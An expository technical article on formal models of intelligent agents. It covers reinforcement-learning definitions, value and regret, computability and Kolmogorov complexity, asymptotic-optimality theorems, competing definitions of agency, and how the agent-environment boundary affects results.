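# Formal models of intelligent agents: agents, environments, reward and computational limits, and the theorems built on them

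## The interaction loop and the form of a theorem about agents

A formal model of an intelligent agent is a mathematical description of something that acts, receives information in return, and collects a score that depends on both. The description leaves out what the agent is made of and most of its inner workings, so the same few definitions can fit a chess program, a rat in a maze and a delivery robot. This lets mathematicians prove theorems about agents in general. A theorem may show that an agent with a certain ability exists, that any such agent must have a certain structure, or that no agent can have the ability.

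Most of the definitions come from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns from rewards. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that control theory uses the same setup but calls the agent the controller and the environment the plant. The more ambitious theory, which looks for agents that can cope with any environment, has separate origins. According to Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, it began in the 1960s, when Ray Solomonoff found a method that rapidly learns to predict any binary sequence with a computable probability distribution. In the late 1990s, Marcus Hutter extended the method from prediction to action. There are strong theorems about his agent, AIXI, but the theory assumes infinite computational resources, so nobody can build the agent as defined.

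### Histories, policies and environments

The model starts from an interface, the fixed sets of signals that agent and environment exchange. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, require only a finite set of actions and a finite set of observations, each with at least two members. At each time step $t$, the agent emits an action $a_t$, and the environment returns an observation $o_t$ and, in most of the theory, a numerical reward $r_t$. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot whose actions move motors and send data packets over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal.

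The history is everything the two have exchanged so far. Write $h_{<t}$ for the history before step $t$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns to every history a probability distribution over the next action. An environment $\nu$ is a rule that assigns to every history and action a probability distribution over the next observation and reward. Together they fix the probability of any history $h$ of $t$ steps:

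$$P(h)=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\pi(a_k\mid h_{<k})\;\times\;\prod_{k=1}^{t}\nu(o_k r_k\mid h_{<k}\,a_k)$$

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, write the product in this split form, where the first product belongs to the agent and the second to the environment. Comparing two agents in the same environment means changing the policy in the first product while keeping the form of the second. The environment alone doesn't determine the probability of a history, because it doesn't specify how actions are chosen.

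A policy can learn even though it is one fixed function. In a game that Legg and Hutter use, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar for a right guess. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one head. A more careful player counts the heads and changes the guess once the coins look biased, and this too is a single function on histories. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) also notes that the behaviour changes while the policy stays fixed, because the history it acts on keeps growing.

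A policy is also a very large object. With two actions and two observations, and ignoring rewards, there are $4^{10}$ histories of ten steps, just over a million, and the policy has to assign an action, or a distribution over actions, to each. An agent program, which is code that computes a policy in real time on a real machine, is distinct from the policy itself, and different theorems apply to it.

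The definitions separate the agent from the environment, which Leike's thesis calls the dualistic model. This model fits a chess program better than it fits a robot whose computer is part of the world, and researchers disagree about where to draw the boundary between agent and environment.

### Reward, discount, value and regret

An agent that acts forever may collect an infinite sum of rewards, and infinite sums are useless for comparison. The usual remedy is a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks each reward according to how far ahead it lies. The value of a policy is then its expected discounted total from the present history onwards:

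$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots\mid h_{<t}\right]$$

Which of two agents is better can depend on the discount factor $\gamma$, which sets how much future rewards count. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that earns 0.9 in every cycle with one that explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and earns 1.0 from then on. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first agent has value 9 and the second about 2. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the values are 900 and about 938.

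A small environment illustrates the definitions. It shows a random bit before the first action. At every step, the agent receives a reward of 1 if its action copies the current bit and 0 otherwise, and then the environment shows a new random bit. Take $\gamma=0.9$. The policy that always copies the bit receives 1 at every step, so its value is $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=1/(1-0.9)=10$. The policy that always outputs 0 matches the bit half the time on average, so its value is 5.

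Those values average over the opening bit. Once the agent has seen the bit, copying is still worth 10, but always answering 0 is worth $1+0.9\times5=5.5$ if the bit is 0 and $0+0.9\times5=4.5$ if it is 1. Value therefore depends on the history. Textbooks more often define it on states of the environment, as *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) notes before defining it on histories. The calculation adds the expected reward now to $\gamma$ times the expected value afterwards. This rule is the Bellman equation, and most methods for computing values are based on it.

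The product formula also applies here. In one possible history, the environment shows 0, the agent plays 0, the environment gives reward 1 and shows 1, the agent plays 1, and the environment gives reward 1 and shows 1 again. The environment contributes a factor of 1/2 for each of the three bits it shows, and the copying policy contributes a factor of 1 for each action, so the history has probability 1/8. With an agent that flips a coin for each action, the probability would be 1/32, and with the policy that always plays 0, it would be 0.

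Conventions differ between papers. Kim and Lee multiply every value by $1-\gamma$ so that values lie between 0 and 1, which turns the 10 and the 5 into 1 and 0.5. Papers also differ on whether the agent or the environment moves first, a choice that Abel and colleagues describe as benign.

The optimal value is the highest value that any policy can reach in a given environment. A deterministic policy that attains it exists if rewards are bounded, the discounts have a finite sum, and the sets of actions and observations are finite. Leike's thesis states these assumptions to guarantee that such a policy exists. Which policy is optimal depends on the environment. If the example is changed so that it rewards the opposite bit, the value of copying falls from 10 to 0.

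Regret is how far a policy's value falls short of the best policy's value in the same environment. The policy that always answers 0 has regret $10-5=5$. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) measures regret without discounting, as the expected reward forgone over the first $m$ steps. The same policy then has regret $m/2$, which grows in proportion to time, whereas a learning agent's regret should grow more slowly.

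Whether an agent has learned can depend on whether the measure is discounted. Leike and colleagues describe two levers, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0, and a policy that pulls the bad lever only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The policy makes ten mistakes in the first thousand steps, and its average loss per step goes to zero, so it has learned by the standard of undiscounted regret. But its discounted value falls short of the optimum by at least the whole missed reward at each of those steps, so its value never converges to the optimum.

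### Environments with states

In the copying environment the next bit and reward depend on the bit now showing and on the action, and on nothing earlier. An environment with this property is a Markov decision process (MDP):

$$\nu(o_t r_t\mid h_{<t}\,a_t)=\nu(o_t r_t\mid o_{t-1}\,a_t)$$

The last observation then contains everything relevant about the past, and researchers call it the state. Most work on reinforcement learning assumes an MDP. The simplest kind is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines, which has a single state and where only the latest action matters. Designers can sometimes turn an environment into an MDP by changing what counts as an observation. According to Leike's thesis, most Atari video games become MDPs when the last four frames count as one observation.

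A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) also has a state that depends on the previous state and the action, but the agent sees only a signal that depends on the state. The example becomes a POMDP if the environment starts with two bits and rewards the agent for copying the bit before the one now showing. The state is then a pair of bits, and the agent sees only the newer one. Any policy that uses only the visible bit is worth 5, while a policy that remembers one bit is worth 10. If the set of states may be infinite, every environment is a POMDP, because the whole history can serve as the state. The POMDP assumption therefore rules out environments only when it limits the number of states.

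### Computability, the halting problem and complexity

A theorem about general agents must cover a wide class of environments. The class of all environments is too wide because most of them have no finite description, so the usual choice is the class of computable environments.

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an unlimited tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. For a given internal condition and the symbol just read, a rule specifies which symbol to write, whether to move one cell left or right, and which condition to enter next. The machine may eventually stop or run forever, depending on its input. A universal Turing machine takes the description of any other Turing machine as part of its input and imitates that machine, much as an ordinary computer runs a program.

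A function is computable if some Turing machine, given any input, stops after finitely many steps with the right output. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, appeal to the Church–Turing thesis, the unprovable hypothesis that Turing machines can compute anything intuitively computable. An environment is computable if a program can calculate each of its probabilities to any required accuracy. Such an environment can still be random. Legg and Hutter note that a typical sequence of coin flips is not computable but its distribution is, so the copying environment is computable.

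Some precise questions have no computable answer. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Running the program gives an answer only if it stops. If some program $H$ always gave the correct answer, a programmer could use it to write another program, $D$. $D$ would take the text of a program and use $H$ to find out whether that program stops when its input is its own text. It would then loop forever if the answer was yes and stop if the answer was no. Given its own text, $D$ would therefore do the opposite of what $H$ predicted. $H$ would be wrong about $D$, so no program can always answer the question correctly.

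Kolmogorov complexity measures how much description an object needs. For a string of bits $x$,

$$K(x)=\min\{\,\text{length of } p : U(p)=x\,\}$$

where $U$ is a fixed universal machine, the reference machine, and $p$ ranges over its programs. In Legg and Hutter's illustration, a string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. Most strings have no such shortcut. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits and far fewer short programs, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. A different reference machine changes $K$ by at most a constant, the length of a program with which one machine imitates the other. For long strings the constant hardly matters, but for short ones it can.

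$K$ is not computable. If a program could calculate it, a slightly longer program could search for the first string of complexity above one million and print it. That program would be far shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction because no program that short can print a string of that complexity.

To apply $K$ to environments, Legg and Hutter number all the computable ones and take the complexity of each one's number. Each environment $\nu$ gets the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$. Each extra bit in the shortest program halves the weight, so an environment of complexity 10 has a weight of 1/1,024, and one of complexity 20 has a weight of about a millionth. The programs are written so that none is the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of all the weights at or below 1. These weights form the universal prior, which formalizes the preference for simple hypotheses. AIXI uses this prior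 for its beliefs, and Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence uses it to average an agent's value over environments.

### The parts of a theorem

A theorem about agents typically shows that, for a given class of agents, class of environments, score and resource budget, some agent in the class meets a stated standard, or that none does. Lattimore and Hutter's results illustrate this form well because they vary the other parts while keeping the environments fixed. The agents are deterministic policies, and the environments are all deterministic computable ones. The score is the gap, at each moment, between the policy's value and the optimal value from the same position. The strong standard requires this gap to go to zero, while the weak standard requires only its average over time to do so. An agent can therefore meet the weak standard while making mistakes forever, as long as the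 fraction of time they take up goes to zero.

| Standard | Discount | Resource budget | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap goes to zero | Any computable discount | Unlimited | No policy meets it |
| Average gap goes to zero | Fixed factor $\gamma$ | Unlimited | Some policy meets it |
| Average gap goes to zero | Any | Policy must be computable | No policy meets it |
| Average gap goes to zero | Weight $1/(k(k+1))$ at step $k$ | Unlimited | No policy meets it |

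The second and third rows show the effect of the budget alone. To prove the third, let $\pi$ be any computable policy, and consider an environment that calculates $\pi$'s next action, gives reward 0 for that action and gives reward 1 for any other. Since $\pi$ is computable, so is this environment, and it belongs to the class. In it, $\pi$ always gets 0, while the best policy gets 1 at every step. The proof needs $\pi$ to be computable, because the environment built from an incomputable policy would in general be incomputable and so outside the class. In the fourth row, the discount causes the failure. It makes the agent look further ahead as it gets older, and no policy can then explore enough without spoiling its average.

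Kim and Lee prove that near-optimal learning is possible for a different kind of agent from those in the first row. Their agent predicts its own future rewards directly, picks a random action with some small probability, and comes within any chosen margin of the optimum in the long run. The result requires a grain of truth, meaning that the agent's prior must give positive weight to the true distribution of its own returns, which depends in turn on how the agent behaves. This doesn't contradict the first row, because the agents, the standard and the assumptions are all different.

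The meaning of the claim depends on the order of "for every" and "there is." The claim that for every environment there is an agent that does well in it is nearly trivial, since the agent can follow that environment's optimal policy without learning anything. The claim that there is an agent that does well in every environment requires a single policy that finds out which environment it is in and adapts.

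Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* proves the matching pair of results for the simpler task of predicting the next bit of a sequence. Every computable sequence has a perfect predictor, which is a program that generates the sequence and outputs its next bit. But no computable predictor learns every computable sequence, because each one fails on the sequence that always continues with the bit it did not predict. For a predictor that always outputs 0, this sequence is 1, 1, 1, 1. For one that starts with 0 and then repeats the last bit, it is 1, 0, 1, 0. A program for the sequence needs only a constant number of bits more than the predictor's own program. Randomising the predictions does not help much, since the sequence can continue with whichever bit the predictor rates less likely, which limits the predictor to about the success rate of guessing.

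The negative theorems need the same care. They show that every computable agent fails to do well in some environment, not that some environment defeats every agent. The environment that gives $\pi$ no reward gives full reward to a policy that always takes a different action from $\pi$, and 1, 0, 1, 0 is an easy sequence for another predictor to continue.

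## What counts as an agent, and where it ends

The theorems so far treat any rule from histories to actions as an agent, and such a rule can describe almost anything. In their work on plasticity, Abel and colleagues point out that the definition of an environment has the same form. Swapping actions and observations turns every agent into an environment and vice versa. For example, the policy that copies the current bit becomes an environment that returns the last bit it received, and the source of random bits becomes an agent that tosses a coin.

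Their interface contains no reward. Adding one breaks the symmetry between agent and environment, because only the agent receives it. Most of reinforcement learning adds one, based on the reward hypothesis that a single number can express any goal. But a modeller can attach a reward to anything, so having one does not show that a system is an agent. A thermostat maps temperatures to "on" and "off," and a rock maps every push to a movement, so both fit the bare definition as well as a person does.

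Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has some plasticity, meaning that its observations influence its actions, and some empowerment, meaning that its actions influence its later observations. This rules out a machine whose output doesn't depend on its input. They also prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and vice versa, so whenever an agent meets this condition its environment does too, as with a thermostat and the room it heats.

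### Goal-seekers and devices

One way to separate the person from the rock is to ask which kind of explanation predicts the behaviour better. The philosopher Daniel Dennett observed that people explain some things by their mechanism and others by their beliefs and goals. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this into a calculation. They describe a device directly, by its rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent by the function it tries to maximise. An observer who starts with even odds then applies Bayes' rule:

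$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

Here $M_g$ is the probability that the goal-seeking hypotheses together assigned to the observed outputs, and $M_d$ is the corresponding probability for the device hypotheses.

A falling stone is classified as a device, because Newton's laws predict its path directly, while saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. The network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo is classified as an agent, because its mechanism is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers while its goal is simply to win. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting."

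Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves through a small maze with four coloured balloons. A device here is a rule that picks the next move from the last move and the kind of cell ahead, and there are about 280 trillion such rules. A goal-seeker heads for one of the balloons by the best route, with some rate of mistakes. The likelihoods they report give these odds:

| Path of the triangle | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
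|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 100 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Goal-seeker | 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | Goal-seeker | 100,000 to 1 |
| 100 random moves | Device | 12 to 1 |

The observer's conclusion can depend on which hypotheses they allow. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, turned away and went to a different one. The odds are about a trillion to one in favor of the device explanation if goal-seekers must keep a single goal, but about 700 trillion to one in favor of the goal-seeker explanation if they may occasionally change goals.

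The verdict also depends on the observer's prior over devices. The universal prior includes an interpreter program that takes any goal and works out the best action for it. With this interpreter, every goal-seeker can also be described as a device, using $c$ extra bits, where $c$ is the interpreter's length. $M_d$ can therefore never fall below $2^{-c}M_g$, and the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed $2^c$ to one, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that also penalises computing time, which gives the interpreter less weight. But this prior doesn't penalise goal-seekers for the time they spend planning, so everything may look like an agent, and they propose a heavier penalty on complicated goals to compensate. The observed behaviour doesn't determine how heavy that penalty should be, which fits the paper's subtitle, "A Relative Definition of Agency."

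### Agents as systems that would adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this method considers only what a system does. A rock that fits a pipe exactly is optimal for blocking the water, but only by accident. And if a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, every description of it is so short that the observer learns little from comparing them. They instead define an agent causally, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The rock is not an agent under this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

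Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so with probability 0.75 it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right finds the cheese with probability $0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.7$, and choosing left finds it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter changes the setup so that the cheese is on the left with probability 0.9, these two probabilities swap, and the mouse goes left if it has a chance to learn of the change.

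To describe such experiments, Kenton and colleagues pair every variable in a causal model with a mechanism, which determines how the variable depends on its causes. The mouse's mechanism is its decision rule, and the cheese's mechanism is the probability of 0.9. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and checks whether any other mechanism responds. Two further checks identify decisions and goals. If the mouse stops responding once its choice has no effects, it was adapting for the sake of those effects, so the choice is a decision. If it responds to a change in some variable even when that variable influences nothing further, it values the variable for its own sake. The mouse does not value its position in this way, because it ignores the ice once its position no longer affects whether it finds the cheese.

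Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, this procedure recovers every decision and every goal and assigns them to the right agents. In the proof, they set up the world so that a goal variable is 1 if the agent chooses one option and 0 if it chooses the other, and then reverse the rule. An agent that maximises the goal has to switch, which reveals the decision. When the choice has no effects, all options are equally good, and a fixed tie-breaking rule prevents any switch.

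The theorem depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that agents choose optimally after every change, so the experiments reveal every real decision. The second is that only decisions adapt for the sake of their effects, so nothing else looks like a decision. Because the second assumption nearly restates the definition of an agent, the theorem supports using the procedure to find agents of this kind more than it supports the claim that agency consists in adapting. The theorem also requires different agents to have separate goals. If a human and a robot share one goal, the procedure merges them into a single agent.

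Whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on what is included with it. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat by itself isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat most trained reinforcement learning systems the same way. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, which no longer learns.

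The answer also depends on how the modeller draws the causal model. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) notes that the theory doesn't define what makes a variable a mechanism. Essentially the same model of the mouse can be written with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent only in the version that has them. Kenton and colleagues accept that the choice of variables matters. In their example of an actor-critic system, a critic predicts the reward of each action and an actor picks the action with the highest prediction. A detailed model of this system contains two agents and a coarser one contains one, and they regard both models as accurate.

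### Many frames for one world

Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames make the division into agent and environment part of the mathematics. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* describes the aim as adding a first-person view, with choices and uncertainty, to a third-person set of possible worlds. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define a frame over a set of worlds $W$ as a set $A$ of options for the agent, a set $E$ of options for the environment, and a function that assigns a world in $W$ to every pair. A frame is thus a table with the agent's options as rows and the environment's as columns. Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, a set of slides, gives a small example:

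| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Umbrella** | Umbrella in rain | Umbrella in sun |
| **No umbrella** | No umbrella in rain | No umbrella in sun |

This definition doesn't include observations, but the table shows what the agent can observe. Garrabrant counts a fact as observable if, for any two rows, some row matches the first when the fact holds and the second when it doesn't. The agent above can't observe rain, because no row represents "umbrella in rain, none in sun." Adding that row and its opposite would make rain observable.

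Exchanging the table's rows and columns swaps the agent and the environment, which reflects the symmetry of the interaction loop. Other operations move the boundary between them. Suppose a team of two players faces three possible plays by its opponents, and each teammate can go left or right. If the whole team is the agent, the table has four rows and three columns. If only one player is the agent, the teammate's choice becomes part of the environment, so the table has two rows and six columns. Both tables contain the same 12 outcomes.

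Unlike the other two proposals, this theory doesn't test whether something is an agent. It takes for granted that the agent can freely choose any row, so a modeller who gives a rock two rows has made it an agent by assumption. Garrabrant and colleagues also leave probabilities and a full treatment of utility to future work. The theory does describe exactly how different divisions of the same world relate to one another.

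### The argument that agency depends on a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue that every attribution of agency requires choices of this sort. Their definition of an agent, which comes largely from the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, has four conditions: an agent has a boundary that makes it an individual, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour in pursuit of that goal. A reference frame is a set of commitments that settles whether a system meets each condition. The argument has one premise for each condition.

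*Individuality.* An observer has to draw a system's boundary before classifying it, and most systems allow several boundaries. A thermostat's boundary could enclose just the sensor and the switch, or the heater as well, or even the person who turns the dial. One could object that these are three different systems, so choosing between them doesn't make any one system's agency relative. Abel and colleagues anticipate this and don't rest their case on individuality alone.

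*Source of action.* A bird is the source of its wingbeats, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball isn't the source of its fall. To make this distinction precise, Abel and colleagues use the causal method of Kenton and colleagues. The result depends on which variables the model includes. If a model of a thermostat contains only the temperature, the switch and the heater, the thermostat's rule stays the same whatever the heater does, so the switching doesn't count as a decision. If the model also includes the designers' choice of rule, the rule responds to what the heater does, and the switching counts as a decision.

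*Goal-directedness.* Every system acts as if it had some goal. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. If every outcome earns zero reward, every action is optimal, so this empty goal is consistent with any behaviour. To decide which goals are meaningful, an observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or for goals that help to predict behaviour. Orseau and colleagues consider a working thermostat a borderline case, where a slightly different principle could change whether it counts as goal-directed.

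*Adaptivity.* The thermostat's output changes with the temperature, but it always gives the same output for the same temperature. It therefore adapts if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change. As noted earlier, behaviour can change while the policy stays fixed, so an observer has to decide which of the two to look at.

Abel and colleagues conclude that agency, which combines these properties, also depends on the frame. They describe the argument as purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of frames, and a proof, to later work. The premises show that nobody can classify a system without making the four commitments, but not that every system's status changes with the frame. Abel and colleagues claim only that the source of action varies with the frame in some cases, and that adaptivity does for many systems. The thermostat's status does change,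 because even with a fixed boundary and an agreed goal, it passes or fails depending on what counts as adapting. A person changes plans on learning that an action has new effects, and so passes on either standard of adaptivity.

### Moving the boundary

Some quantities depend on where the boundary between agent and environment is drawn. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, starts from programs that learn Atari games. Such a program usually shrinks the screen image before its neural network processes it. This step can count as part of the agent or part of the environment, and the program runs identically either way. But the choice can change the optimal policy, the optimal value, the value of each state and the terms of the Bellman equation. It doesn't change the expected reward of a fixed policy from the start of the game.

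A robot with a separate motor controller shows how the optimal policy can change. Its planner picks a route, and its controller sets the power to the wheels. A long route always earns a reward of 0.8. A steep ramp earns 1 if the robot climbs it and 0 if it slips. The ramp is wet half the time, and only the controller can sense this. The existing controller always applies full power, which works when the ramp is dry but fails when it is wet. Low power would work on the wet ramp.

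If the controller is part of the environment, the agent is the planner alone. The ramp earns 0.5 on average, so the optimal policy takes the long way and earns 0.8. If the controller is part of the agent, the agent can sense the floor and choose the power, so the optimal policy always takes the ramp, uses low power on a wet floor, and earns 1. If the existing planner always chooses the ramp, the robot earns 0.5 on average wherever the boundary lies, but its regret is 0.3 with the controller outside the agent and 0.5 with it inside.

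The boundary can also change what a theorem guarantees. In Jiang's smallest example, only one action is available, and it earns 1 in situation A and 0 in situation B, which are equally likely. The learner can't tell A from B, and its only candidate value function predicts 0.5 every time. If the boundary hides the difference between A and B, there is one situation with a random reward, and the prediction matches the expected reward. If the boundary leaves A and B distinct, the prediction is always off by 0.5. A standard theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5 in the first case but only −0.5 in the second, even though the learner behaves identically in both and no reward is ever negative.

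The same example explains a known difficulty with the Bellman error, which measures how far a candidate value function is from satisfying the Bellman equation. The error is zero when there is one situation and positive when there are two, but the learner's data look the same in both cases, so the learner cannot determine the error from any amount of such data.

At the extreme, the environment's state can include the outcome of every future random event. The environment is then deterministic after its random start, and its optimal policy is that of an agent who knows all the outcomes in advance. When guessing fair coin flips, this policy is always right, while no real player can expect to be right more than half the time. A large regret may therefore reflect a boundary that gives the ideal agent information the real agent could never have.

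### Whether a frame makes agency arbitrary

Whether something counts as an agent can depend on the frame without being arbitrary, although Abel and colleagues call the commitments in a frame arbitrary. A passenger walking through a moving train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground, and nobody can choose either number. Likewise, once the frame is fixed, nobody can choose the results of the methods above. An observer who has chosen the hypotheses and the prior can't choose the odds for the triangle in the maze, and an experimenter who has chosen the variables can't choose whether the mouse changes direction.

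The purpose of a question often determines the frame as well. For an engineer who can rewrite only the robot's planner, the right regret is 0.3, because no planner can do better than 0.8 with that controller. For an engineer who can rewrite both the planner and the controller, it is 0.5. Each number measures how much that engineer could improve the robot, so the two engineers don't disagree about it.

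This reply has limits. Physics has exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, but the theory of agency has only partial ones. Garrabrant and colleagues can convert one table of options into another, but their tables don't yet include probabilities. Jiang proves guarantees for a standard learning algorithm using only quantities that stay the same wherever the boundary lies. In the example with situations A and B, his theorem guarantees 0.5 under both descriptions. Purpose also helps less when it is unclear which parts of the world belong to the agent, as when an environment contains a simulation of the agent. And for a borderline case like the thermostat, two reasonable observers with the same purpose may still choose different frames. Abel and colleagues suggest comparing frames by how well they predict and explain, but leave open which principle should decide.

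## Environments and the rules of interaction

Once a modeller has drawn the boundary around an agent, what the agent can learn depends on the class of environments it might be in. In a wider class, the agent can assume less about its environment, so the guarantees on its learning are weaker. In all the classes below, the environment stays the same until the agent acts, as in a board game, although real environments often change while the agent is choosing its next action.

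### From bandits to all computable environments

In a bandit, actions do not affect the rewards of later actions. A bad choice lowers only the reward at that step, and the learner can estimate each arm's value by averaging its past rewards. Some loss is still unavoidable. Leike and colleagues cite a lower bound on worst-case regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$ for $K$ arms and $T$ steps. With ten arms and a million steps, this is about 3,200, ignoring a constant factor.

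In a Markov decision process, an action also moves the agent to a new state, so a mistake can leave it in a worse one. Theorists therefore usually assume that the process is ergodic. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, by Cohen, Catt and Hutter, defines this to mean that a suitable policy can get from any state to any other with probability 1. In an example from Legg, a pebble moves around a ring of 20 cells by the roll of a die. The agent chooses the direction and earns a reward when the pebble lands on cell 5 or cell 15. Every cell always remains reachable, so the agent can recover from any mistake.

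Legg proves that a single agent can learn to act optimally in every ergodic MDP. But recovering from mistakes takes time, and the lower bound on regret over $T$ steps rises to the order of $\sqrt{DSAT}$, where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ is the number of actions, and $D$ is the expected number of steps the agent needs to travel between the two states that are farthest apart. With 100 states, four actions and $D = 20$, $\sqrt{DSAT}$ is about 89,000 for a million steps.

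In a partially observable process, the learner must also work out the state from its history. This is easier when the learner has a list of possible ways to summarise the history and knows that one of them yields an MDP, but not which one. Leike and colleagues report that the learner can then achieve regret of the order of $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, if that MDP lets it recover from its mistakes.

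The widest class in common use contains all computable environments. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, the environment gives a reward only if the agent correctly labels the number of the current time step "prime" or "composite." Situations in this class need never repeat, and simple exploration methods fail. Suppose an agent explores at step $t$ with probability $1/t$, and an important effect can be observed only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Over an infinite lifetime, the agent explores at only two of those steps on average, including step 1.

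Fast learning across the whole class is impossible too. Legg imagines a row of buttons, exactly one of which gives a reward. With a million buttons, 20 bits are enough to specify the right one, but an agent that doesn't know which it is must press about half a million wrong ones on average. In sequence prediction, by contrast, the total error of Solomonoff's method grows only in proportion to the length of the description.

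### Resets and traps

Many learning programs play the same game repeatedly from the same start. Legg turns a repeated game of fixed length into a bandit by treating everything the agent does in one game as a single action. If the agent may react to what it sees during the game, that action must be a complete plan. A game of three moves with two actions and two possible observations has $2^7=128$ such plans, and a game of ten moves has $2^{1023}$. Restarting the game therefore doesn't make learning fast, but it limits the harm from any mistake to one game.

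An agent with a single life has no such limit. Consider two environments in which the first action determines all later rewards. In the first, going left leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever, and going right leads to a reward of 0 at every step. In the second, these rewards are swapped. The agent cannot tell which environment it is in before it moves.

Let $p$ be the probability that a policy goes left. Over $m$ steps, its expected regret is $(1-p)m$ in the first environment and $pm$ in the second. These add up to $m$, so at least one of them is $m/2$ or more. No policy has low regret in both, however much computing power it has. The environments are deterministic and have only a few states, so the result depends entirely on the first action being irreversible. With a reset every $L$ steps, the agent could go left in the first episode and switch if it earned nothing. Its regret would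 then be at most $L$, however many episodes followed.

### Optimal from here on

Since regret measured from the start can be hopeless, theorists often compare the agent with the best policy from its present position. The strong and weak standards in Lattimore and Hutter's theorems both do this. Scale all values to lie between 0 and 1. A policy $\pi$ is strongly or weakly asymptotically optimal for a class if it meets the matching condition with probability 1 in every environment $\mu$ of the class:

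$$\text{strong: }\; V^*_\mu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})\to 0, \qquad \text{weak: }\; \frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})\right]\to 0.$$

Both standards are lenient about traps. In the example with two environments, every policy is optimal after the first action because later actions make no difference. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent stuck forever in "hell" counts as optimal, and they believe that no theory of learning in environments with traps can avoid this.

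No deterministic policy meets the strong standard in all deterministic computable environments under a computable discount. The proof is easiest to follow with $\gamma=0.9$. In one environment, "up" earns 1/2 and "down" earns 0. Each "down" lowers the scaled value by 0.05, so a strongly optimal policy must stop playing it after some step $T$. A second environment is identical up to step $T$. After that, the first two "downs" in a row still earn nothing, but the third and every later one in the run earn 1. Always playing "down" is then worth $0.9^2=0.81$, but the policy receives the same rewards as in the first environment, so it keeps playing "up" and earning 1/2.

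A randomised policy can escape this argument. If it plays "down" at step $t$ with probability $1/\log t$, it never plays "down" for the last time, and it will try runs of "down" of every length infinitely often. Its value still approaches the optimum, because value averages over the policy's future coin tosses and the probability of a harmful one goes to zero. The agent Inq uses randomness in a similar way, but bases its probability of exploring on how much it expects to learn. According to Cohen and colleagues, Inq is strongly optimal in all computable environments if the discount factor is fixed.

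Lattimore and Hutter's own positive result is for the weak standard, also with a fixed discount factor. Their policy works through a list of all deterministic computable environments and acts on the first one that fits the history. At step $n$, it also has a probability of $1/n$ of starting a burst of about $\log n$ random actions. Over the first million steps, it explores for at most a few hundred steps on average.

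The first step of the proof is that the policy eventually settles on one candidate, because it only moves forward through the list and never passes the true environment, which always fits. Now suppose that acting on that candidate kept producing large losses. Infinitely many bursts of random actions would then begin at moments of large loss. In each burst, the random actions have a fixed chance of matching the actions that are optimal in the true environment for long enough to show that the candidate is false. With infinitely many bursts this is certain to happen, which contradicts the policy having settled.

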